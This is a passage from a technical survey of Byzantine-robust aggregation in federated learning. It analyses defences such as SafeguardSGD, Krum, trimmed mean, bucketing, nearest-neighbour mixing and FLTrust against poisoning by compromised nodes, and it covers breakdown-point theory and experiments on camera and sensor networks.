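| Attack designed against SafeguardSGD | 89.3% | 23.1% | 21.4% | 12.5% |

Krum's guarantee does not cover four compromised nodes out of ten, but even with three, Krum reached only 22.4% accuracy under "A Little Is Enough". SafeguardSGD evicted none of the nodes with false labels, and their updates did no measurable harm. The attack in the last row, which stays just below the eviction thresholds, lowered SafeguardSGD's accuracy by 2.4 percentage points on CIFAR-10. The drop was larger on CIFAR-100, a harder task with 100 classes, where SafeguardSGD reached 60.0% under this attack and 68.0% under "A Little Is Enough".

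To set the thresholds, the researchers first had to run the task on an honest node, so an operator needs at least one node known to be honest. Permanent eviction is also risky, as Karimireddy and colleagues point out. A camera that freezes for a day and then recovers would stay excluded. Allen-Zhu and colleagues offer a variant that readmits every node at the end of each long window, and it still performed well under the "A Little Is Enough" attack. Karimireddy and colleagues object that its performance depends heavily on the window's length.

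A more serious problem for sensor networks is that the proof assumes identically distributed data. In the earlier example, the honest warehouse camera's sum would fall behind the office cameras' sums by about 4 every round, much faster than the sum of an attacker with a shift of 0.3. SafeguardSGD would therefore evict the camera before the attacker. Local momentum would also make the camera stand out more, because it removes the noise that partly masks the difference.

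### Fire detection with five cameras

Argyrou, Bahroun and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Fire Detection with a Rotating Coordinator*, compared Krum, centred clipping and SafeguardSGD on a sensing task. They collected 18,790 indoor images, with and without fire, from eight public sources, and used 9,206 for training, 5,152 for validation and 4,432 for testing. They divided the training and validation images among five nodes that stood in for cameras. Each node passes its images through a fixed, pretrained network and trains only a small classifier on the results. The classifier has 328,450 weights, so a full update is 1,283 kilobytes. Sending only the largest 5% of the changes cut this to 128 kilobytes and lowered the score by 0.8 percentage points.

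The score is balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on images with and without fire. In the attack tests, the same node was compromised throughout and could not see the others' updates. It reversed its update, scaled it, added random noise to it, halved it ("stealth-flip" in the paper), or reversed it and shrank it to a tenth (a form of inner-product manipulation). The table gives averages over three runs and, in brackets, the round in which SafeguardSGD evicted the attacker.

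| Attack | Krum | Centred clipping | SafeguardSGD, fixed server | SafeguardSGD, rotating coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.13% | not given | 95.75% | 95.65% |
| Reversed | 96.01% | 95.01% | 95.53% (3.0) | 95.75% (1.0) |
| Scaled | 96.09% | 96.67% | 95.71% (2.0) | 96.05% (1.0) |
| Noise | 96.10% | 95.64% | 95.46% (1.0) | 95.37% (1.0) |
| Halved | 95.43% | 95.28% | 95.50% (16.7) | 95.78% (16.0) |
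| Inner-product manipulation | 95.94% | 95.39% | 95.45% (6.3) | 95.45% (6.3) |

SafeguardSGD found the attacker every time, which Krum and centred clipping are not designed to do, but evicting the attacker did not make the model more accurate. Krum scored higher than SafeguardSGD with a fixed server under four of the five attacks. Under inner-product manipulation, Krum was ahead by half a percentage point, even though SafeguardSGD had removed the attacker by about the sixth round. Many of the differences are probably due to chance, because all the scores lie within 1.7 points of each other and the rotating version scored higher under three of the attacks than with no attack.

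The attacks may have been too weak to reveal differences between the defences. If the four honest nodes send similar updates, a plain average that includes the one malicious update still points the right way. It is 90% as long as it should be when that update is halved, 78% under inner-product manipulation, and 60% when the update is fully reversed. Argyrou and colleagues did not test plain averaging under attack, so the experiment does not establish that a defence was needed against these three attacks.

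Halving an update is an odd attack because the update keeps its honest direction. SafeguardSGD detects that the node's sum grows more slowly than the others', though the paper describes the attack as a partial inversion. It took 28 rounds to evict a node that shortened its updates by 30% and 10 rounds to evict one that shortened them by 80%. It did not reliably evict a node that shortened them by 20% or less. An honest camera whose images the model already fits well would also send short updates.

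The fire study also used longer windows than the original experiments. Argyrou and colleagues chose windows of 10 and 30 rounds, which they attribute to Allen-Zhu and colleagues' recommendations. Ten rounds in their study amount to 20 passes over the data, while the original experiments used windows of one and six passes.

With no attack, plain federated averaging scored 98.35%, Krum 96.13% and SafeguardSGD 95.75%. The two defences scored 2.2 and 2.6 points lower than plain averaging, a bigger drop than any attack in the table caused. At face value, they more than doubled the error rate. But plain averaging ran for up to 50 rounds and the attack tests for up to 100, and the paper does not show that the two setups otherwise matched.

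Another reason to doubt that filtering caused the gap is that SafeguardSGD kept all five nodes in the rotating version without an attack. Each node served as coordinator for 20 of the 100 rounds, and evicted nodes cannot serve. SafeguardSGD averages the updates of every node it has not evicted, so it should have done about as well as plain averaging, yet it scored only 95.65%. Some other difference in training probably explains most of the gap, so the gap is not a sound measure of how much filtering harms honest nodes.

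The rotating version does not depend on one permanent server. At the end of each round, the coordinator passes the model, the running sums, the list of trusted nodes and the record of who took part to the next eligible node. An eligible node has never been evicted, was available in at least 80% of the last five rounds, and responded in each of the last three. Accuracy and eviction times stayed close to those with a fixed server, and the system also ran on six separate cloud machines. However, a compromised node can become coordinator before it is evicted, as happened once under inner-product manipulation. The final score did not suffer, but the five attacks alter only a node's own update, and a compromised coordinator could also falsify the running sums or remove honest nodes from the list.

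The attack tests covered one attacker that never changed its behaviour, and every node held similar data. Argyrou and colleagues also tried a split in which about 70% of each node's images came from one class, but only with plain averaging and honest nodes. The score fell slightly, to 98.18%. They did not test whether SafeguardSGD would keep all five honest cameras under that split or evict one for recording more fires than the rest.

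## Why differences between honest nodes limit every rule

Local momentum averages away gradient noise, but not lasting differences between honest nodes. After a thousand rounds, the warehouse camera's running average is still near −3 and the office cameras' averages are still near 1. Because these differences persist, an attacker can pass as an unusual honest node throughout training, which limits what any aggregation rule can achieve.

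### Two ways to measure the differences

The theorem on whole training runs summarised these differences in one number, G. Let ∇ℓᵢ(w) be the gradient of node i's loss at the model w, and let ∇ℓ(w) be the average of these gradients over the honest nodes. The nodes satisfy G-dissimilarity if, at every possible model w,

average of ‖∇ℓᵢ(w) − ∇ℓ(w)‖² over the honest nodes ≤ G².

In *Robust Distributed Learning*, Allouah and colleagues used two data points to show that even least-squares regression can violate this condition. Each of two honest nodes holds one input x and one target y, and its loss is ½(wx − y)². The first node has x = 1 and y = 0, so its gradient is w. The second has x = 0 and y = 1, so its gradient is always 0. The average gradient is w/2, and the variance is w²/4. The variance grows from 1 at w = 2 to 100 at w = 20, and no fixed G² bounds it for all w.

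If training stays in a limited region, a finite G exists, but it must be large enough to cover the worst model in that region. The resulting guarantee can be very loose for the models near the end of training, which are the ones that matter.

(G, B)-dissimilarity lets the variance grow with the average gradient:

average of ‖∇ℓᵢ(w) − ∇ℓ(w)‖² over the honest nodes ≤ G² + B²‖∇ℓ(w)‖².

In the two-point example, the squared average gradient is also w²/4, so the condition holds with G = 0 and B = 1.

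For sensors, G mostly reflects disagreement about which model is best, and B reflects how unequally informative the nodes' data are. Suppose air-quality sensors jointly learn a weight w that measures how strongly humidity inflates their readings. Each has the loss ½(wx − y)², where x is the humidity above some reference level and y is the resulting excess in the reading. If every sensor has x = 1, but the right weight is 8 for half of them and 12 for the rest, the gradients are w − 8 and w − 12. Their variance is 4 at every w, so G = 2 and B = 0.

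Now suppose the right weight is 10 everywhere, but only a third of the sensors are on a humid coast, with x = 1. The rest are in dry air, with x = 0, so their data give no information about the weight. The gradients are w − 10 on the coast and 0 inland. Their average is (w − 10)/3, and their variance is 2(w − 10)²/9, which is twice the square of the average. Here G = 0 and B² = 2. More generally, if a fraction p of the honest sensors have the same nonzero gradient and the rest have gradient 0, B² is (1 − p)/p.

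### Two networks that send the same gradients

With G-dissimilarity alone, the breakdown point is 1/2. Allouah and colleagues proved that with (G, B)-dissimilarity it falls to 1/(2 + B²). The argument is easiest to follow with 20 humidity sensors, five of them compromised:

1. The server does not know which nodes are compromised, so it has to allow for any five.
2. In the first network, five honest coastal sensors send w − 10 and ten honest inland sensors send 0. The five compromised nodes pose as coastal sensors on which humidity has no effect, and send w.
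3. In the second network, humidity really has no effect. The five nodes that send w are the honest coastal sensors, and the five that send w − 10 are compromised. The ten inland sensors are honest and send 0 again.
4. Both networks satisfy the same conditions, with G = 0 and B² = 2.
5. At every model, the server receives the same 20 gradients from the same 20 nodes. Whatever it does with them, it ends with the same weight in both networks.
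6. The best weight is 10 in the first network and 0 in the second. Any weight the server chooses is at least 5 away from one of them.

The same argument works for numbers larger than 10. If the five nodes sent w − 1,000, G and B would not change, but the server's weight would be at least 500 away from the best weight in one of the networks. The error can therefore be arbitrarily large when a quarter of the nodes are compromised.

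Step 5 also applies to more than one round of aggregation. Keeping a history for each node does not help the server, because the compromised nodes behave in every round exactly as honest nodes with different data would. Choosing the final weight at random does not help either, because the average of the excess losses in the two networks is at least 4.2 for any weight.

Under the trimmed mean, the model does not move from any weight between 0 and 10. At w = 4, for example, five nodes send −6, ten send 0 and five send 4. Trimming five values from each end leaves only the ten zeros.

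In this kind of network, the formula 1/(2 + B²) means that the server fails once there are as many compromised nodes as honest nodes with information. The uninformative sensors are honest, but they cannot help the server decide which of these two groups to trust.

| Share of honest nodes with information | B² | Breakdown point |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 1/2 |
| One half | 1 | 1/3 |
| One third | 2 | 1/4 |
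| One tenth | 9 | 1/11 |

The published proof is slightly more general. It gives the middle group of nodes a little information instead of none, and varying that amount yields a second result for networks that have not reached the breakdown point.

The theorem's first premise, that the server has only the nodes' reports, is the weakest for a real sensor network. An operator often has other information about the nodes. A weather map shows which sensors are in humid air, and a portable reference instrument could check one coastal reading. Either might distinguish the two networks.

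### The smallest possible error below the limit

When f/n is less than 1/(2 + B²), the error is limited but not zero. Allouah and colleagues proved that for any method there are honest losses satisfying the conditions on which the final loss exceeds its minimum by at least

(1/8μ) × f/(n − (2 + B²)f) × G²,

where μ is the lower limit on how sharply the average honest loss curves. The middle factor depends on how many nodes are compromised. For a network of 20 nodes it takes these values:

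| Compromised nodes | Factor with B = 0 | Factor with B² = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.50 | no limit |

With B² = 2, going from two compromised nodes to four raises the factor from 1/6 to 1, which multiplies the unavoidable error by six. With B = 0, the same change multiplies it by less than three.

The factor is also the squared distance, in units of G/μ, between the best models of the two indistinguishable networks in the proof. With G = 1, μ = 1, B² = 2 and four compromised nodes, that distance is 1. Four nodes have the loss 1.5(w − 4/3)², twelve have w²/6, and another four have 1.5w². The best weight for the honest nodes is 1 if the last four are compromised and 0 if the first four are. A server that picks 0.5 has an excess loss of ½ × 0.5² = 1/8 in both cases, which matches the formula, and any other weight does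 worse in one of them.

The corresponding result for neural networks is that, for any method, the squared gradient of the honest loss at the final model can be as large as ¼ × f/(n − (2 + B²)f) × G².

Allouah and colleagues also analysed how close a robust rule can come to these limits. If the rule has robustness coefficient κ, the nodes use all their data in every gradient, and κB² is below 1, then the average squared gradient over T rounds is at most

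κG²/(1 − κB²) + 2L(ℓ(w₀) − ℓ\*)/((1 − κB²)T).

The second term shrinks to zero as training continues. If a rule has the lowest possible coefficient, κ = f/(n − 2f), then the condition κB² < 1 becomes f/n < 1/(2 + B²). The first term then equals f/(n − (2 + B²)f) × G², which is four times the lower bound.

In 2023 Allouah and colleagues knew of no rule with that coefficient, so they could not show that any rule works right up to the breakdown point. The trimmed mean has that coefficient, because the earlier calculation for 17 nodes holds for any n and f.

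The factor 1 − κB² also slows training. Removing one compromised node from the first humidity network leaves 19 nodes, four of them compromised. At w = 4, five honest nodes send −6, ten send 0, and the four compromised nodes send 4. Trimming four values from each end leaves one −6 and ten zeros, which average −0.55. The honest average is −2, so the model moves in the right direction at 27% of the speed it would have with the honest average, and it eventually reaches the correct weight of 10. In this network, 1 − κB² is also 27%. Allouah and colleagues observed slower training in their experiments but left open whether every method has to slow down.

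### What momentum leaves behind

These results assume noise-free gradients. With noise, the permanent error that Ruan and colleagues derived in April 2026 is, up to constants, κ(G² + σ²)/(1 − κB²), and local momentum reduces it to κG²/(1 − κB²).

They also proved that this remainder is tight, using an example with only two nodes, both honest. Favouring one honest node over the other changes the model that training converges to. With G = 1, B² = 2 and κ = 1/3, the nodes' gradients are 2.22w + 0.5 and −0.22w − 0.5. Their plain average is w, so the best value of w is 0. The rule in the proof amounts to a weighted average that gives the second node 79% of the weight, the most that κ = 1/3 allows. Training then settles at w = 0.99. Momentum cannot correct this because the example has no noise to remove.

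Allouah and colleagues' lower bound applies to every possible method. Ruan and colleagues' lower bound applies to the worst rule with a given κ, and it shows that no better guarantee can be derived from κ alone. A particular rule with the same κ, such as the coordinate-wise median, may still do better, because its errors need not always point in the most harmful direction.

The proof for momentum also holds for a much smaller fraction of compromised nodes than its summary suggests. The main text requires κB² to be below a constant, which the appendix gives as 1/56. With B² = 2, κ would have to be below 1/112. Since κ is at least f/(n − 2f), fewer than one node in 114 could be compromised. Ruan and colleagues note that a constant learning rate relaxes the requirement to 1/28, which would still allow fewer than one in 58.

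Their experiments suggest momentum is useful well beyond that range. With four of 17 nodes compromised and very different data on each node, momentum improved the results of all four rules on handwritten digits under each of three attacks. It did the same on CIFAR-10 with a larger network. In both cases the rules still did worse than an average over the honest nodes alone, which fits the theory. The CIFAR-10 comparison somewhat favours momentum, though, because the researchers reported the best of 25 settings with it and the best of five without it.

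They also ran a test with 20 honest nodes and artificial losses, and the final error rose with both B² and κ, as predicted. But they designed the aggregation rule to make the largest error that κ permits, so the test checks the mathematics and provides little evidence about how ordinary rules behave.

### Estimating G and B

An operator who wants to apply these limits needs values for G and B. For some simple models there is a formula. If every honest node's loss is convex (bowl-shaped), and the average honest loss curves by at least μ, Allouah and colleagues proved that the condition holds with

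- G² equal to twice the variance of the honest gradients at the best shared model, and
- B² = 2L_max/μ − 1, where L_max is the sharpest curvature of any honest node's loss.

This value of B is safe but often much too high. In the two-point example, L_max is 1 and μ is 1/2, so the formula gives B² = 3 and a breakdown point of 1/5. But the condition holds with B² = 1, which gives a breakdown point of 1/3. If all nodes had identical data, the true B would be 0, but the formula would still give a B² of at least 1.

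Allouah and colleagues estimated the constants for a handwritten-digit classifier by sampling. They trained the model without compromised nodes, then measured the honest nodes' gradients at 101 points on the straight line between the trained model and a very distant one with every weight set to 10,000. For each of 100 candidate values of B², they found the smallest G that satisfied the condition at all 101 points, and they kept the pair that gave the lowest error bound.

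The estimate made the theory much more useful, because the bound based on G alone was far larger. But a single line can miss models where the honest nodes differ more, so the true constants may be higher. The candidates for B² also stopped at (n − 2f)/f, the value at which the guarantee breaks down, so the method cannot detect that a network has passed its breakdown point.

Measuring how much honest nodes differ also requires knowing which gradients are honest. A server under attack does not know this, and a compromised node could make the nodes look more different than they are, or more alike. An operator could take the measurements in a supervised trial before deployment, but they would go out of date when a camera is moved or the seasons change.

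More than one pair of values for G and B can be valid. Raising B usually allows a lower G, and each valid pair gives its own bound. Even if one pair gives a breakdown point of 1/4, robust aggregation may still be possible with 30% of nodes compromised, because another valid pair may have a smaller B and therefore a higher breakdown point.

### How well the bounds match experiments

The best-known evidence for a lower breakdown point comes from an experiment on handwritten digits. Allouah and colleagues trained a simple classifier with ten honest nodes, each holding pictures of a different digit, and between one and nine compromised nodes that reversed their gradients. They tested the trimmed mean, the coordinate-wise median, the geometric median and Krum, in each case after averaging every update with its nearest neighbours. All four failed to converge once more than a quarter of the nodes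 were compromised.

A limit of one quarter would correspond to B² = 2, but the experiment does not establish that B² = 2 caused the failure. The paper reports no separate measurement of B for this experiment, and every failure point below one half matches some value of B. The four rules may also have failed before the theoretical limit, since their coefficients can be higher than the best possible one.

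A worse attack might succeed with fewer compromised nodes. Only one honest node had pictures of sevens, so a single compromised node could compute its gradients from sevens labelled as ones. The server would then have one node labelling sevens as sevens and another labelling them as ones, with no way to tell which was honest. Reversing gradients is a much cruder attack, so surviving it with three compromised nodes does not show that the worst case is less severe than the theory allows.

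Another experiment compared the predicted error with the measured error in least-squares regression, using 20 honest nodes with one data point each and up to 19 compromised nodes. For this task the researchers could calculate μ and L exactly. The bound followed the measured loss closely when few nodes were compromised, and the two curves had similar shapes on a logarithmic scale. When more than a quarter of the nodes were compromised, the predicted loss was higher than the loss before training, so the bound was no longer informative. Allouah and colleagues attribute this to loose constants in the proof.

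That match is weaker evidence than it appears. The researchers measured κ in the experiment itself, as the largest ratio of squared error to honest variance across all rounds and four attacks, rather than taking it from a formula. The comparison therefore tests whether a known κ leads to the predicted loss. An operator would have to predict the loss before an attack, using a proven value of κ that may be several times higher.

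The theory is more reliable for comparing situations than for predicting accuracy. It correctly implies that training tolerates fewer compromised nodes when the honest nodes' data differ widely, and that the damage rises steeply as the number of compromised nodes nears the limit. It does not provide a percentage of compromised nodes below which a particular network is safe.

### How the differences change during training

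Both constants have to hold at every model, but honest gradients may differ much more at the start of training than at the end. *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression* (Toso, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) calculates how these differences change as the nodes fit a regression model. Each honest node has its own true weights and computes its gradient from τ new readings in every round.

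For linear regression, they split the variance of the honest gradients into three parts:

- The first comes from differences between the nodes' true weights, and it never goes away.
- The second comes from measurement noise and shrinks in proportion to 1/τ.
- The third grows with the squared average gradient, as the B² term does, but its coefficient also shrinks in proportion to 1/τ. It arises because each node's small sample of inputs differs by chance from the others'.

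For example, suppose half the honest nodes have a true weight of 9 and the other half 11. The inputs are spread evenly around zero with an average square of 1, there is no measurement noise, and each node's loss is the average of (y − wx)². Training starts at w = 0 and moves towards the best shared weight, 10. The variance of the honest gradients is then approximately as follows.

| New readings per round | Variance at w = 0 | Variance at w = 10 |
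|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 7.2 | 4.0 |

With ten readings per round, the variance falls by almost nine-tenths during training. A guarantee based on a single fixed G would have to use the starting value throughout. In later rounds, almost all the variance comes from the real difference between 9 and 11, which more readings cannot reduce.

B² is about 0.8/τ in this example, or 0.08 with ten readings. Toso and colleagues conclude that a network can satisfy the condition κB² < 1 by collecting more data in each round instead of finding a rule with a lower κ. With enough readings, their guarantee holds for any robust rule and any f below half of n. The remaining error is proportional to κ times the differences between the true weights, plus a noise term that shrinks as the number of readings per round grows.

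This is consistent with the breakdown point of 1/(2 + B²), because Toso and colleagues assume that every node's inputs have the same spread in every direction, so all the honest losses have the same curvature, apart from sampling error. The humidity network violates this assumption because its inland sensors always have x = 0, and taking more readings in dry air would leave B² at 2.

Nodes that know how their inputs vary can rescale them to meet the assumption. This works if all the nodes need the same rescaling. But suppose the inland sensors had a typical humidity value of 0.05 instead of 0. Scaling it up to 1 would change their true weight from 10 to 0.5, while the coastal sensors' weight stayed at 10. The losses would then curve equally, but the best weight would differ between the two groups, so the rescaling would replace a large B with a large G.

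A camera or thermometer that records continuously can supply the new readings needed in every round. If a node instead trains repeatedly on a small stored dataset, the chance differences between samples are the same in every round and no longer average out. Toso and colleagues leave that case to future work. They extend the analysis to some nonlinear models, again assuming that all honest nodes draw their inputs from the same distribution, but they report no experiments.

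## Ways to reduce the damage from heterogeneous data

The error that remains after long training is roughly κG², where κ depends on the aggregation rule and G measures how much honest nodes differ. Bucketing and nearest-neighbour mixing are meant to lower κ by averaging updates before applying an ordinary rule such as Krum. Other methods change how the server treats distant updates, give the server more information, or no longer require all nodes to share one complete model.

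### Averaging random groups

Karimireddy and colleagues proposed bucketing as a step that can precede any existing rule. In each round, the server does the following:

1. Shuffle the n updates at random.
2. Split them into groups of s, called buckets.
3. Average the updates in each bucket.
4. Apply the robust rule to the bucket averages.

Suppose nine honest cameras train one weight. Five indoor cameras send 1 and four outdoor cameras send −1, so the honest average is 0.11. The median is 1 in every round, so the outdoor cameras never influence the model. If the server instead shuffles the values into buckets of three and takes the median of the bucket averages, the result is ⅓ or −⅓, depending on the shuffle. Over all possible shuffles it averages 0.19, which is much closer to the honest average.

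Bucketing averages updates in random groups of s, which divides the typical squared distance between honest inputs to the aggregation rule by about s. It also regroups the nodes at random each round, so the rule does not exclude the same nodes every time.

The drawback of bucketing is that one compromised node spoils the average of its whole bucket. If four of 17 nodes are compromised, buckets of two give nine averages, of which four may be false, so the compromised share can rise from 24% to 44%. Buckets of three give only six averages, and four false ones would be a majority. With n nodes, f of them compromised, the bucket size cannot safely exceed n/(2f). If five or more of the 17 nodes are compromised, this limit allows only buckets of one, which is the same as not bucketing.

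Karimireddy and colleagues proved that bucketing gives Krum and the geometric median an expected squared error proportional to the compromised fraction times the spread among honest inputs. No aggregation rule can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The proof applies when the compromised fraction is below a quarter for Krum and below a half for the geometric median.

Bucketing reduces the spread of honest updates only in expectation, as Allouah and colleagues point out. If four honest nodes send 1, 1, −1 and −1, a random shuffle into buckets of two has a one-in-three chance of pairing the equal values. The bucket averages are then 1 and −1, as far apart as the original updates. An attacker can do the most damage in such rounds.

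### Averaging nearest neighbours

Nearest-neighbour mixing, which Allouah and colleagues introduced in 2023, involves no chance:

1. For each update, find the n − f updates nearest to it, counting the update itself.
2. Replace the update with the average of those n − f.
3. Apply the robust rule to the n mixed updates.

In the earlier example with seven nodes, each honest update's five nearest neighbours are the five honest updates, so all five mixed updates equal (1.0, 1.0). F and G, which sent (10, −10), each become (4.6, −3.46) because three of their five nearest neighbours are honest. The coordinate-wise median of the seven mixed updates is (1.0, 1.0), compared with (1.1, 0.9) without mixing.

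Mixing shrinks the honest spread because the lists overlap. With 17 nodes and f = 4, each list has 13 members, and any two lists share at least nine. A compromised update can enter an honest node's list, but only by being closer than some honest update that it displaces. The proof turns this into a bound in three steps:

1. A node's list and the honest set both have n − f members, so at most f members of the list are compromised, and they displace equally many honest ones. The squared distance from the mixed update to the honest average is therefore at most 4f/(n − f) times the average squared distance from that node's original update to the honest updates.
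2. Averaged over all honest nodes, the second distance is twice the honest variance. The mixed updates therefore lie, on average, within a squared distance of 8f/(n − f) times the honest variance from the honest average.
3. The rule adds its own error, which is at most κ times the variance of the mixed updates.

Together these steps give the mixing lemma. If a rule has robustness coefficient κ, then the same rule after mixing has a coefficient κ′ with

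κ′ ≤ 8f/(n − f) × (κ + 1).

The table evaluates the lemma for two networks, using the proven coefficients from Allouah and colleagues.

| Network | Rule | κ without mixing | Bound on κ′ with mixing | Lower bound for any rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n = 17, f = 4 | Krum | 8.67 | 23.8 | 0.44 |
| n = 17, f = 4 | Trimmed mean | 3.85 | 11.9 | 0.44 |
| n = 1,000, f = 10 | Krum | 6.06 | 0.57 | 0.010 |
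| n = 1,000, f = 10 | Coordinate-wise median | 4.08 | 0.41 | 0.010 |
| n = 1,000, f = 10 | Trimmed mean | 0.062 | 0.086 | 0.010 |

In the small network, 8f/(n − f) is 2.46, so the lemma does not improve the guarantee for any rule. In the large one it is 0.081, and Krum's guarantee becomes more than ten times stronger. The trimmed mean does not benefit in either network because its true coefficient already equals the lower bound. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* states that, in general, the lemma helps only if f/n is below κ/(8 + 9κ), which is always less than one-ninth.

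Mixing doesn't help when only one node has unusual data either. Suppose nine office cameras send 1 and the warehouse camera sends −3. A server that allows for one compromised node replaces −3 with 0.56, the average of −3 and eight 1s, but the median of the mixed values is still 1. Any rule with a finite κ has to return 1 here, because the nine cameras that sent 1 might be the only honest ones.

### The 2023 test on handwritten digits

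Allouah and colleagues also tried both methods in their experiment on handwritten digits, with four compromised nodes out of 17 and very different data on each node. Honest nodes sent local momentum. In two of the five attacks, "A Little Is Enough" and "Fall of Empires", the attackers chose the attack strength each round to push the rule's output as far as possible from the honest average. Plain averaging without an attack reached 98.03% accuracy. The table compares each rule's lowest accuracy across the attacks, given earlier, with the results for bucketing and mixing. All figures are averages over five runs.

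| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.19% | 36.10% | 70.07% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.48% | 42.80% | 75.20% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.45% | 42.80% | 79.04% |
| Geometric median | 57.86% | 39.83% | 75.27% |

Mixing raised the worst case for all four rules, while bucketing lowered it for the geometric median. Bucketing gives the same result for the median and the trimmed mean because trimming four of the nine bucket averages from each end leaves only the median. How the four rules rank with mixing is uncertain because the standard deviations across runs ranged from about 3 to 9 percentage points.

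Mixing lowered the geometric median's score under the "A Little Is Enough" attack from 92% to 81%. It improved the worst-case score by helping against the other attacks, under which the geometric median alone had fallen as low as 58%.

All these figures are the highest accuracy reached at any point in the 800 training steps. They overstate how well every method would do in practice, because an operator without a clean test set would not know when to stop training.

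The lemma cannot explain these gains because it gives no guarantee when four of 17 nodes are compromised. More likely, mixing reduces the error on the updates that arise in practice, which κ does not measure. In a separate experiment on CIFAR-10, Allouah and colleagues measured the error in each round relative to the honest standard deviation, and it was consistently lower with mixing than with bucketing.

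The truncated-quadratic paper retested both methods in 2026 with 20 nodes, under an enlarged version of inner-product manipulation. With bucketing, the rules failed when more than four nodes were compromised, although without it they withstood at least six. With mixing, they stayed accurate with up to nine compromised nodes when half of the training data was sorted by digit before distribution. But with six compromised nodes, mixing stopped working when more than 80% of the data was sorted, because honest updates were then so far apart that compromised ones were often among their nearest neighbours.

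### Dropping distant updates instead of shortening them

Centred clipping shortens a distant update to length τ, but the update still pulls in its original direction. If all compromised nodes pull the same way, the result is biased even when the server starts from the true honest average. The truncated-quadratic rule, published in July 2026, removes this pull:

1. Start from a reference vector v.
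2. For each update within a distance τ of v, compute its difference from v. Count every other update as a difference of zero.
3. Average the differences over all n nodes, add the result to v, and repeat.

The name comes from the loss that these steps minimise, which grows with the square of an update's distance up to τ and is constant beyond it. Moving an update that is already farther than τ still farther away therefore has no effect.

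In the seven-node example with v = (0.9, 0.9) and τ = 0.5, the first pass gives (0.97, 0.97), and further passes converge to the honest average of (1.0, 1.0). Repeated centred clipping with the same radius would settle about 0.2 away from that average, because F and G would still influence every pass.

The radius in the proof depends on the honest average and variance, which the server does not know. The paper estimates the average with the coordinate-wise median and the spread with the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance from the median. On MNIST, these estimates worked about as well as the true values. This is one answer to the open question of how to set τ automatically.

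The table shows the lowest accuracy across six attacks on MNIST with 20 nodes, six of them compromised. None of the other rules in the table used bucketing or mixing.

| Share of data sorted by digit | Truncated-quadratic rule | Best other rule |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 93.4% | 86.8% (coordinate-wise median) |
| 60% | 92.5% | 52.8% (coordinate-wise median) |
| 70% | 92.1% | 10.3% (trimmed mean) |

The rule's advantage was mainly against attacks that send large false updates, which it is designed to drop. With half of the data sorted, it reached 95.4% when compromised nodes reversed their gradients, while the Huber rule, a close relative of centred clipping, fell to 9.8%. The Huber rule did slightly better against attacks that stay within the spread of honest updates, reaching 95.1% under "A Little Is Enough" compared with 93.4% for the other rule.

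The gain therefore depends on harmful updates lying farther from the centre than most honest ones. The rule also drops honest outliers. In the ten-camera example, nine of the ten values are equal, so the estimated spread is zero and the rule drops the warehouse camera.

For a compromised fraction δ below one half, the paper proves a coefficient of κ = 4δ/(1 − 2√(δ(1 − δ))). With four compromised nodes out of 17, κ is 6.2, compared with a lower bound of 0.44; with ten out of 1,000, it is 0.050, compared with 0.010. The permanent error is therefore of the same order as the lower bound when δ is small. The paper proves the same coefficient for centred clipping with a suitable radius, so only the bias analysis and the experiments are evidence that dropping works better than shortening.

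### Learning a weight for each node

Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, learn the nodes' weights in the average along with the model. The weights must add up to 1, at most s of them can be above zero, and none can exceed a cap t. With 17 nodes, s = 13 and t = 1/13, the server must drop four nodes and weight the rest equally. A higher cap lets some of the remaining nodes count for more than others.

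The method, called FedLAW, needs two exchanges for each update of the model:

1. The nodes send their gradients at the current model.
2. The server takes a trial step using the current weights and sends out the resulting model.
3. The nodes return their loss and gradient at the trial model.
4. The server raises a node's weight if its first gradient agrees with the weighted average of the new gradients, and lowers the weight in proportion to the node's reported loss. It keeps the s largest weights and adjusts them to satisfy the constraints.
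5. The server takes the real step from the original model, using the new weights.

Parsa and colleagues tested FedLAW with 200 nodes, up to 40% of them compromised. On CIFAR-10, with moderately different data across nodes and false labels, it reached 70.5% accuracy, compared with 62.2% for the best alternative, Bulyan, which selects updates with Krum and then refines them with a median. With very different data and inverted gradients, the figures were 59.4% and 56.2%. Under the "A Little Is Enough" attack, FedLAW did about as well as the strongest alternatives. The comparison included bucketing but not nearest-neighbour mixing, which had a better worst-case result than bucketing in the 2023 test.

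Parsa and colleagues argue that flexible weights can correct an imbalance among the honest nodes that remain after filtering. But the objective also gives more weight to nodes with low losses. If the model fits a warehouse camera's pictures badly, the camera would report a high loss and lose weight, and the model would then fit those pictures even worse. A compromised node could also report a loss of zero to gain weight, though Parsa and colleagues provide a separate robustness result for false losses.

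Their main guarantee assumes that honest gradients and losses differ by a limited amount and that no compromised update is longer than the longest honest one. A server can approximate the second condition by shortening long updates. Larger samples shrink the part of the error bound that comes from sampling noise, but not the parts that come from differences between nodes. Those parts grow with the number of compromised nodes, not just their fraction. With ten of 1,000 nodes compromised, the bound allows a bias of at least seven times the honest standard deviation, whereas the trimmed mean's coefficient limits its error to a tenth of one standard deviation.

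The lower bound under heterogeneity still applies with the second exchange, because the nodes report their own losses. Compromised nodes can pose as honest nodes with different data by computing both their gradients and their losses from invented data, so the server cannot distinguish the two networks in the proof.

### Clean data at the server

A server with trustworthy data of its own can break that tie. Xiaoyu Cao, Minghong Fang, Jia Liu and Neil Gong used this idea in FLTrust, which they published in 2020. The server collects a small clean dataset and computes its own update from it in every round. It then does the following:

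1. Compute the cosine of the angle between each node's update and the server's. The cosine is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite.
2. Use the cosine as the node's trust score, replacing negative values with zero.
3. Rescale every node's update to the length of the server's update.
4. Average the rescaled updates, weighted by their trust scores.

A compromised node gains nothing by sending a very long vector, and it has no influence if its vector points away from the server's. Cao and colleagues reported accuracy close to that of attack-free training with 40–60% of the nodes compromised and about 100 clean examples. The method can still work when most nodes are compromised because the server's reference vector does not depend on what the majority sends.

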